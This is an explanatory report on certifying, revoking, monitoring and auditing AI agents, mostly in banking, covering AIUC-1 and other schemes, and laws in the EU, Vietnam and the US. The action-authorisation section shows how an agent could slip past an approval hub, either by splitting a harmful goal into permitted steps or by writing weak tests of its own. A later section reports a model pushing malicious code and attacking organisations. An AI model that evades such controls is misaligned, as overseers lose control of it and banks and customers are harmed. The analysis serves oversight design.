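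*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, does the opposite of soft-fail. The software that carries out an agent's actions refuses every high-consequence action if it can't get a fresh revocation status. This is safer for an agent that moves money, but an outage at the certifier could stop agents at every bank that uses it. Stopping an agent that watches for money laundering is also risky, because suspicious transfers continue unscreened.

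### When the notice arrives but nothing stops

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether an agent really stops once a system reports that its permission is gone. They divided revocation into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: its software queues a signed notice.
- C2: the receiving system acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiving system checks and stores it.
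- C4: every gateway, meaning software that sits between agents and their tools, confirms that it now blocks the agent.
- C5: independent checks find that the agent caused no further effects during a stated period.

They set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud and two receivers, each serving four gateways, then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so delivery appeared successful to the sender. However, 112 of the 225 calls that followed went through and changed real files or database entries. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separate set of machines.

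The proportion is not an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice, because Liu and colleagues had assigned exactly 112 calls to the cut-off gateways. The experiment does show that a system can report successful delivery while half its gateways still let the agent act. In a further test, where an agent chose its own calls, 344 calls got through after the revocation and 145 had an effect. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

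Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only with evidence from C0, C4 and C5, and only for the gateways and period examined. No system can deliver a revocation to a gateway that is permanently cut off. Short-lived permissions help because the gateway can reject an expired one without receiving a message.

Buyers should ask vendors for this kind of evidence. Biometric Update reports that the gateway in the British assessment can revoke a compromised agent everywhere at once, but the assessment examined whether the product can protect itself, not whether each advertised function works.

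Stopping the software may not end the bank's obligations either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. If the bank has presented the agent as acting on its behalf, a customer who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing of the revocation, can still hold the bank to the result.

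### Ten certified agents in a row

Banks may well split the work between several agents. Suppose ten agents handle each case in turn, and each keeps customer data confidential with probability 0.99. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten keep it confidential is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If we don't assume that the agents fail independently, the chance that none of the ten fails on a given case is at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90, which happens if no two agents ever fail on the same case. It could be as high as 0.99 if they always fail together. At 10,000 cases a day, up to 1,000 could have a breach, compared with 100 for a single agent.

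Agents that share a model are likely to fail on some of the same cases. This overlap improves the joint figure but makes one agent less useful as a check on another.

The floor also depends on each agent achieving 0.99 while it works with the others. A certifier who tests the agents separately measures something else, because each one gets tidy test inputs instead of whatever its neighbour produces. Engineers handle this with assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component i, they show that it has a property Φᵢ as long as an assumption Aᵢ about its surroundings holds. They then check that the components satisfy one another's assumptions:

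Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ ∧ … ∧ Φₙ ⟹ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ

Suppose one agent converts customers' names to plain Latin letters and another screens them against the sanctions list. The certifier tested the screening agent on the assumption that every conversion keeps different names distinct. If the converting agent's certificate guarantees only that the output uses plain Latin letters, the screening agent can miss a match even when both agents meet their certificates. Writing down the assumption would expose the gap before release.

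Luong Tuan and Sanyal point out that language-model agents violate a premise of the classical method, because the same message can produce different outputs. They suggest replacing each guarantee with a probability, as in the calculation above. Free text adds another difficulty, because the assumption has to cover everything one agent might write to another, including a misleading summary or an instruction copied from a customer's email. No certifier can list all of that.

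They also suggest defining the team's operational envelope as the intersection of its members' envelopes. This fails for permissions if the agents have different jobs. An agent that may only convert names and one that may only file reports have no permitted action in common, so the team could do nothing. Allowing everything that any member may do isn't safe, because an attacker might combine one agent's access to data with another's ability to send messages. Their third suggestion, checking the types and order of messages between agents, looks more practical because ordinary software can do it. They leave a full treatment to future work.

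Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If five of the ten agents belong to suppliers, the bank can't inspect or stop them without the suppliers' cooperation. Version binding also becomes harder, because if each agent changes once a month, some part of the team changes about every three days.

Revoking one agent's authority can also affect the others. *VERA* (2026) addresses workflows in which an agent may have authority from more than one source. If the compliance and fraud departments have both authorised the screening agent and the fraud department withdraws, the agent should keep working for compliance. It should stop only when both have withdrawn. VERA therefore revokes a particular delegation instead of disabling the whole agent and everything below it.

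### Authorising each action

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal to govern actions instead of agents avoids much of this. The agent may plan as it likes but has no credentials to carry out certain listed actions. He illustrates the method with an agent that has written new software and wants to put it into live use:

1. The agent asks a central service, the hub, for permission to deploy. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
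2. The agent collects statements from three independent sources, which report on the automated tests, the code review and the security scan. Each source signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that the signatures match keys it already knows, that every statement carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved it with no comments left unresolved, and the scan must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.
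5. If all the conditions hold, the hub deploys the software itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that outsiders can recheck.

In the example, the tests covered 94.2 percent of the code. If one reviewer had not yet approved it, the hub would refuse no matter how persuasively the agent argued. The agent can't forge an approval because it doesn't hold the reviewers' signing key, and it can't reuse last week's approval because the identifier would be wrong.

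A certificate issued months earlier can't establish that this build passed its tests today. The hub's checks remain meaningful after someone changes the agent's model or prompt, because they don't depend on either. Suspecting a test doesn't help the agent produce a valid signature. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no trial of it in operation.

The hub controls only the actions on its list. If it requires evidence for deployment but not for editing the live database, an agent could do the same damage through the database. Somebody has to decide which actions are dangerous and may overlook one, just as the author of an operational envelope may.

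False data gets through as well. If a bank's screening service misses a sanctioned customer because it strips accents from names, it will sign a statement that the customer matches nobody on the sanctions list, and the hub will accept it. In the deployment example, an agent that wrote its own weak tests could get a true statement that they all passed. The two reviewers might notice, but the policy doesn't require the tests to be good.

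The hub would also miss a harmful goal split into permitted steps. For example, an agent could deploy one harmless-looking change that collects customer data and another that sends reports to an outside address, each with perfect evidence. Facts can also change between the check and the action, as when someone discovers a vulnerability a minute after the scan. Short expiry times reduce that risk, and Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a final check just before execution for facts that can change suddenly.

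When the hub checks an action, it could require one more piece of evidence, a fresh signed statement that the agent's certificate is still valid. An agent whose certificate had been revoked would then lose its listed actions at the next request, without anyone having to find every copy of the agent.

Governments are moving towards checks of this kind. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand called for a central decision point for every action an agent takes. That would cover more actions than Salfeld-Nebgen's list.

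### Monitoring the live agent

Luong Tuan and Sanyal would also keep checking the safety properties after release. Their proposed monitor adds each new event to a record of what the agent has done and tests every property against that record. If it finds a violation, it logs it and either pauses the agent, undoes the action or alerts a person. Because the monitor checks the whole record, it could detect a pattern, such as several small transfers to one account, that a check on each transfer might miss.

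The monitor can reverse a database entry, but some harm can't be undone, such as a customer learning that the bank has reported him. The bank should hold back any action that could cause such harm until the check is complete.

Some properties are also hard to monitor accurately. Code can verify whether an identity check came before account access, but recognising a disclosure in free text probably takes another language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's agent sends customers 10,000 messages a day and 5 of them disclose a report. If the monitor catches four of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages, staff will get about 104 alarms a day, of which 100 are false. Staff may soon start dismissing the alarms without reading them.

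The monitor has to interpret what the agent is doing before it can test a property. For this, Luong Tuan and Sanyal suggest software that picks out names and other items from the agent's text and matches them to the ontology. If that software drops accents, as the Vietnamese bank's agent did, the monitor will miss the same customers the agent missed.

Their design doesn't link the monitor to the certificate. The monitor could pause the bank's agent ten times in one day, and the certificate would remain valid until it expired or someone changed the software. The certifier could specify in advance which findings suspend the certificate, such as one confirmed disclosure or a failure rate well above the one measured in testing. The bank would also have to send those findings to the certifier, even when doing so could mean losing the use of its agent.

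## Who issues certificates, and what keeps issuers honest?

A bank that reports its agent's failures may lose the use of the agent. Certifiers face a similar conflict of interest, because refusing a certificate may lose them a customer. Companies have begun to sell certificates for AI agents, so this conflict already exists. The most prominent scheme is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

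### AIUC-1

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AIUC had raised about €47 million in total by September 2026. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR.

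The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on computer security, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describe what they require:

- **Data and privacy:** limits on the data an agent can reach, and filters on what it sends out.
- **Security:** defences against injected instructions and misuse of tools.
- **Safety:** outside testing, monitoring, and human review of outputs flagged as harmful.
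- **Reliability:** tests for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls.
- **Accountability:** named owners, formal approvals, plans for failures and checks on suppliers.
- **Society:** guardrails against cyberattacks and threats to national security.

Some of the AIUC-1 controls involve testing an agent's behaviour, while others involve paperwork. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls under safety and society, and advises buyers to ask what testing supports them.

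The vendor first fixes whatever falls short of the standard. AIUC then attacks the working agent with its test scenarios, and an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does these audits, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC issues the certificate, which is valid for 12 months, and retests the agent every quarter. Mindgard, which sells testing tools for agents, found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a retest. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a certified agent passed its last retest or failed it and is still being fixed.

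The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for one of its own products. Neither number is very informative without the list of scenarios, because many may be variants of the same attack, and a voice agent faces different attacks from a tool that reads company documents. TecnoAndroid reports that AI also runs the tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check. If those people mainly look at the failures, they will miss faults that a lenient AI judge has passed.

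AIUC-1 certifies an agent or a system of agents. The result is pass or fail rather than graded, according to the notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and its first auditor. The notes also claim that the audit report, at about 100 pages, replaces around 70 percent of the questions customers normally send to a vendor, which is probably a large part of what vendors are paying for.

The scheme has gained standing quickly. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC to offer what the two call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on a supplier's general controls, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

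### What other schemes certify

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a public list in which cloud and AI providers document their security and privacy controls. At Level 1 a provider assesses itself, and at Level 2 a third party assesses it. The level indicates who did the assessment but doesn't measure how safe the provider's agents are.

Since June 2026, a provider already listed in the registry can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to its entry if it holds an AIUC-1 certificate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The registry also accepts certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management system an organisation uses to govern its AI. A bank could therefore see evidence about an organisation and evidence about one of its agents in the same entry. If a vendor sells five agents and only one is certified, the bank would have reason to ask which one the trustmark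 covers.

The three BSI services announced in October 2026 all examine products, and none is specific to agents. Biometric Update describes what each one covers. The performance test examines a finished language-model application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, and can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. The description doesn't mention tool use, so a good result would be little evidence of whether the bank's agent files its reports. The risk-management assessment evaluates how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, model or module, against American and international guidance. The third service, for high-risk biometric systems such as remote identification and emotion recognition, covers technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where relevant, its models and data.

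The consulting company Accenture certifies the agents in its own catalogue, the Agent Gallery. Its *Certifying Agents* sets out two scales. The first has five levels of autonomy, with the same user roles as Feng and colleagues' scale, from operator to observer. The second has seven levels of readiness, each with stricter conditions than the last. A prototype needs a security grade of D and a pass on synthetic data. An agent for general use inside a company needs a B, a pass on real data and a load test. Customer-facing agents need an A. Agents in regulated work, which would include the bank's agent, also need a full audit trail and a compliance sign-off.

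This is the most finely graded of these schemes, and unlike the Trust Certificate, it ties each grade to a permitted use. However, Accenture's table of conditions doesn't account for the first scale, so a fixed script and a fully autonomous agent need the same B for internal use, even though nobody may be watching the autonomous agent. Accenture also bundles the code snapshot, test plans and results so that software can check them for tampering. This can protect the evidence from later changes, but it doesn't remove Accenture's interest in having many agents in its gallery.

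| Scheme | Object | Assessor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent or system of agents | AIUC tests, an outside auditor reviews evidence | Certificate or none |
| STAR Registry | A provider's controls | The provider at Level 1, a third party at Level 2 | Level shows who checked |
| BSI performance test | A language-model application | BSI | Report on results and weaknesses |
| BSI risk assessment | A product, model or module | BSI | Certificate, report and mark |
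| BSI biometric service | A high-risk biometric system | BSI | Preparation only, until BSI's designation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | An accredited certification body | Certificate or none |
| Accenture | An agent in its gallery | Accenture | Seven readiness levels, security grades A to D |

### The vendor chooses, and AIUC does most of the rest

Under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and then picks the auditor. A vendor of anti-money-laundering software could submit a version that only flags transactions and sell a bank a version that also files reports. The vendor could do this without being dishonest, and the certificate would be accurate, but the bank would have to read the certificate's scope to notice the difference.

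Auditors have their own reason to be lenient because they compete for repeat business. *What to Make of AIUC-1* notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2. If, hypothetically, each of three auditors had an independent 20 percent chance of overlooking a missing control, a vendor that tried them in turn would have about a 49 percent chance of finding one who overlooked it.

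AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor can't shop for an easier set. But this concentrates power in one firm, which also writes the standard, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC also decides who may audit, whereas a separate accreditation body approves the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba won its AIUC-1 accreditation in November 2026 after a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, a customer-service company. Watching an auditor at work is a sensible way to judge competence. It is a weaker check on independence when the observer earns money from the resulting certificates, because an auditor who is too strict costs the observer business too.

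Many of the participants have more than one role. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, says it is only an independent assessor and does no consulting, but Schellman (2026) lists "certification guidance" among its services under its partnership with AIUC. BSI offers the audit of operational controls for AIUC-1 (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) and also sells its own assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance helps develop the standard and displays its trustmark. Fieldguide sells software to auditors, holds an AIUC-1 certificate for its own agents, and supports AIUC-1 audits on its platform.

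Some of this overlap is hard to avoid in a new field with few experts, but it leaves few people in the scheme who would gain from saying that a certificate means less than its holder claims. The tests and audits support only the claim that an agent withstood certain attacks and that its vendor had certain controls in place. Dattani went further in the announcement by Fieldguide (2026), saying that "auditors can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

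### Do losses fall on the certifier?

AIUC cofounders Kvist and Dattani reply that insurance keeps the company honest, because it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. They made the argument in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. They say the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752 had to pay for every insured house that burned down, so it wrote building rules and sent inspectors to check that houses followed them. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. An insurer pays more claims if its rules are too loose, but nobody buys its policies if they are too strict.

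The idea has support outside the company. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals that would let AI developers choose which government-licensed private body certifies them. It favours mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessment of the risk.

For AIUC, a lot depends on whose capital pays the claims. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and that a partner company issues the policies and pays the claims. In this account, AIUC designs the policies, prices the risk and earns a commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. AIUC's own statements are consistent with this. Its announcement about ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" offer the cover, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim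 that major insurers back its policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor pays $60,000 for certification and $100,000 for a year's insurance. AIUC keeps 15 percent of the premium, and another 5 percent if claims stay low. The agent then causes a loss of $5 million. The partner pays the $5 million, while AIUC still earns $75,000 from the vendor and misses only the $5,000 bonus it could have earned by certifying a better agent.

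The stronger check on AIUC is that the partner might stop working with it, which would wreck the insurance side of its business. The partner has good reason to watch the quality of the tests, but will find this difficult at first because insurers, as Kvist himself says, don't know how to price AI risk. AIUC offers its test results as a substitute for the missing history of claims, so the partner is using AIUC's tests to judge the agents that AIUC certified. Only claims can show that the tests were too lenient. If the partner has insured 100 agents and expects two claims a year when the true average is four, it still has about a 23 percent chance of seeing two or fewer in the first year.

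The argument also fails for several kinds of loss:

- **Uninsured agents.** A vendor can buy the certificate without the insurance. If that agent fails, neither AIUC nor its partner pays.
- **Losses above the limit.** The insurer has no financial reason to care whether a $50 million disaster becomes a $500 million one.
- **Losses nobody claims for.** A house fire is obvious and its owner files a claim. When the bank's agent fails to flag a suspicious transfer, the people harmed are usually strangers who never learn of it.
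- **Losses that come together.** Insurers rely on most of their customers having no claim in a given year. Certified agents may share a model, so one faulty update could affect many of them at once.

The founders' argument is therefore strongest for frequent, visible, moderate losses, such as when a customer-service agent quotes the wrong refund, and weakest for the failures that a bank or regulator would most want a certificate to rule out.

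Insurance terms could still help buyers judge an agent. An insurer that doubts an agent can charge more, lower the coverage limit or exclude certain losses, so the terms are a kind of graded verdict from a company with money at stake. A bank could ask the vendor for those terms as well as the certificate, and should ask the reason for any exclusion of regulatory penalties or missed sanctions matches.

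### The example of credit ratings

The closest precedent for certificate issuers in *What to Make of AIUC-1* is the credit rating agency. Companies pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and investors rely on the ratings without paying for them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

The problem in both situations is that the customer wants a good result, but someone else relies on it. A vendor that fails its AIUC-1 tests has paid and gets no certificate. AIUC's founders reject the comparison because they have a stake in the insurance. That stake is a real difference, but a smaller one than they suggest. Quarterly retests are another difference, because the certifier has to keep testing after it has been paid.

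In one respect, certifiers of AI agents may be harder to keep honest than bond rating agencies. A bond either pays or defaults, so investors eventually find out how good the ratings were. Nobody routinely counts the mistakes that certified agents make, and a bank that discovers some has good reasons to keep quiet, so a lenient certifier could keep its reputation for years.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards for audits of AI companies, and most would suit agents too. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to use standard contracts that stop them from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power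 to withdraw accreditation. Two people from AIUC, including Dattani, are among the paper's many authors, although authorship doesn't imply that they endorse every claim.

The simplest change would be for the bank to choose and pay the certifier itself. Banks that use the same agent could share the cost. A single buyer can't easily fix the other problems. In particular, it can't make certifiers publish how many agents failed and how many attempts the others needed. A high pass rate wouldn't prove leniency, since vendors fix faults before the final test, but a certifier that had never refused anyone would need to explain why.

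### Grading the audit as well as the agent

Two certifiers can issue certificates that look identical to a buyer but rest on very different evidence. Suppose 100 agents apply, 50 of them sound and 50 with a serious fault. One certifier does a shallow audit, based mainly on what the vendor supplies, and approves 48 of the sound agents and 25 of the faulty ones. The other does a thorough audit and approves the same 48 sound agents but only 2 faulty ones. About a third of the first certifier's approvals are mistakes, compared with one in 25 of the second's.

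Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, so an audit at the highest level could conclude with great confidence that a system is dangerous.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all of the most capable AI. At AAL-2, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors need more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine risks across the whole company.

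Auditors at the higher levels take less for granted and examine all the relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and recommend research and early trials to make them feasible.

Auditors need more access to reach conclusions with more confidence. Depending on the audit's scope and level, they may need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, how the company allocates its computing power, and records of decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditing also has to continue over time, so the paper combines occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a major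 release or incident and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

These levels are meant for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a certifier of banking agents would have to adapt them. A basic version could state whether the certifier or the vendor wrote the tests, whether the certifier ran the agent itself or read the vendor's logs, and whether it had access to the code and the earlier failures. The certificate would then give both the verdict and the basis for it, such as "approved, on evidence the vendor supplied". A deployment gate might accept that certificate for an agent that sorts office post but refuse it for one that screens customers against sanctions lists.

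A grade would also discourage superficial audits. A certifier that spends three months on an audit and one that spends three days can both issue an approval, so the vendor has an incentive to hire the second. If buyers could see the difference, some vendors would pay for the longer audit. However, the certifier shouldn't be the only one to set its own grade, since it would then be tempted to inflate the grade instead of the verdict. The auditor of auditors would be well suited to grading certifiers' work.

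### Access by consent

Even an honest evaluator can only examine what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues report that when AI companies do share private information with outsiders, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Readers may be unable to tell whether someone softened or withheld an unfavorable result.

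Government evaluators are in a similar position. According to Brinsa, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. In AISI's tests that July, the previous version had tried to push malicious code into a real software project, but the institute had no power to insist on testing the new one. Anthropic hasn't explained the decision, and Brinsa allows that it may not have been entirely the company's own.

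Mythos 5.1 did well in AISI's October analysis, so the missing access seems to have done no harm in this case. But the analysis came too late to affect the release, and if the findings had been bad, customers would already have been using the model.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company could see things that no test of the finished product reveals. They might, for instance, have questioned Anthropic's choice to release the version of Mythos 5 that had not gone through some alignment exercises. Outsiders learned of that choice from Anthropic itself, after the model had attacked real organisations.

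The value of the pledges will depend on terms that the companies are free to set. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or whose contract the company can end at any time, has little more independence than an employee. Evaluators would need the right to report serious concerns outside the company, and it would help if unexplained dismissals automatically became public. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said in October that certification should be proportionate to the risks "as we see it". Brinsa points out that if "we" means the developers, they decide how much testing their own models need. Brinsa wants independent assessment after any major increase in autonomy, under criteria published in advance.

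A bank's certifier can test the agent as often as it likes without asking the model's developer, but it can learn how the developer trained the model and what earlier tests found only if the developer or an embedded evaluator publishes that information. If the certifier cannot verify those facts, the certificate should name the company that supplied them.

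## Which laws require certification before release?

A vendor can ignore all these private schemes unless a customer or a law requires a certificate. None of the laws and initiatives described here requires one for every AI agent. The European Union and Vietnam require an assessment before release for certain high-risk uses, but they usually let the supplier assess its own system. The main American measures are voluntary or concern developers of the most capable models.

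### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what they are for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, contains the main definitions. An agent needs an assessment if three things are true:

1. **It is an AI system.** The Act means a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Practically every agent qualifies.
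2. **It has a link to the EU.** Someone sells it or puts it into service there, or people in the EU use its output. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is also putting it into service.
3. **Its use is high-risk.** Either the use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, policing and credit checks, or the agent is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

The bank's anti-money-laundering agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III, as adopted in 2024, doesn't name screening for money laundering. Annex III does cover judging whether a person is creditworthy, so an agent that decides on personal loans would normally be high-risk.

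The provider, meaning the company that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name, has some influence over which requirements apply. They depend partly on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A vendor that advertises a general office assistant may therefore have fewer legal obligations than one that advertises the same software for approving loans.

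### Self-assessment or a notified body

A conformity assessment demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own work and declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies, as INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure* shows. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an officially designated outside assessor, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

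Every category in Annex III except biometrics uses self-assessment, according to Springlex (2024), which reproduces the original Act. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* says that a provider of biometric systems may also choose self-assessment if it has applied the official technical standards, but needs a notified body if those standards don't exist or it applied only part of them. This may be why BSI is seeking designation for biometric systems in particular.

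The vendor of a loan agent would therefore assess its own product. In ISO/IEC's terms, that is a first-party assessment, not certification. Regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to approve the agent before release. A notified body would add independence, but a bank shouldn't assume that the body ran anything like 1,800 scenarios, because it mainly reviews management and documents.

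The system either complies or doesn't, with no conditional verdict. Luong Tuan and Sanyal designed their three verdicts around the Act's articles on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But the Act sets no general pass rate, so a score of 96 percent wouldn't by itself establish compliance. A provider may sign its declaration electronically, but software could then confirm only who signed it.

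### Substantial modifications and later deadlines

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

If the vendor of a loan agent planned for monthly updates to its table of interest rates, those updates wouldn't require a new assessment. Using the agent to screen job applicants would require one, because its purpose would change. Correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment would void a Trust Certificate but wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

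The EU's rule is more practical and resembles the FDA's change control plans. But the vendor may have to rerun many of its tests to find out whether a new prompt affects compliance. A vendor that self-assesses also makes the first judgement about whether its own change is substantial.

None of this binds the loan agent yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

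The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, states that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since a provider without standards has to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough. The regulation also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude software whose only function is automation, convenience or efficient service. This will keep some agents inside regulated products out of the high-risk category.

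### Does Vietnam require verification in finance?

The legal texts support only a small part of what Luong Tuan and Sanyal write about Vietnam's 2025 AI law. They say the law mandates the kind of verification they propose for financial services, and they describe AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027.

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as translated on the government's news site, VGP, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system enters service and again after significant changes. The Prime Minister decides which high-risk systems need certification by a registered or recognised outside body. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess their systems themselves or hire such a body.

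The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) settles much of the question. Vietnam Briefing counts 31 transport systems on the list and only two in banking:

- **Automatic transactions.** The system can create, change, confirm and approve high-value transactions, and nobody reviews them before they go through.
- **Automatic credit decisions.** The system makes the final decision on a loan above a threshold set by the central bank, and no credit officer independently approves it.

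Providers may assess both kinds of system themselves. The list doesn't mention insurance or screening for money laundering. An agent that only flags transactions, files reports and escalates cases fits neither banking entry, though it might if the bank also let it release large payments on its own. Providers must also classify their own systems under the law's general criteria, so an unlisted agent could conceivably count as high-risk, but the law sets no rule for the whole financial sector.

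The new law's transition period gives systems already operating in healthcare, education and finance 18 months from 1 March 2026, until September 2027, to meet whatever duties apply to them. That deadline doesn't make them high-risk. In fairness to Luong Tuan and Sanyal, their paper dates from June 2026 and the Prime Minister issued the list on 30 June.

VietnamPlus reports that the central bank has drafted further requirements for AI in banking. Customers could complain about an automated decision, and a person would have to review it. This would help customers after a bad decision, but it wouldn't require testing the AI before release.

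Both banking entries apply only when no person checks the decision. A bank could therefore avoid the assessment by having an employee approve each large payment without examining it, unless the central bank or the ministry decides what counts as a genuine review.

The law doesn't require a machine-verifiable certificate. It requires a machine-readable format only for marks on generated audio, images and video. It also lets regulators order a provider to suspend, recall or reassess a system after a serious incident, a power that the Trust Certificate doesn't provide.

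### Voluntary verification in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and in effect from 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

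According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The law prescribes no verdicts and requires no signed certificate. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers, so a company that wants an approved verifier may have to wait a year after the law takes effect. Publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any product.

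The law partly addresses the conflict of interest in private certification. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports. However, a company could still choose not to rehire a strict verifier.

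The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A bank could use the registry to check who audited a vendor, but an auditor's registration wouldn't show whether the vendor's agent works.

### Auditing a developer or approving an agent

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, from 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also focuses on companies. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

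An audit of a developer may find that the company ignores its own safety rules or hides bad test results, which a certifier who tests only the bank's agent would probably not learn. But the audit would miss the Vietnamese bank's fault, which was in the agent's configuration. The company that built the agent might also be too small to count as a frontier developer. A bank therefore needs evidence about both the developer and the agent.

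Luong Tuan and Sanyal report that the Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses identity, security and interoperability (how well systems work together). The initiative doesn't require anyone to certify an agent, but a common way to identify agents might help a bank confirm that it is running the version the certifier tested.

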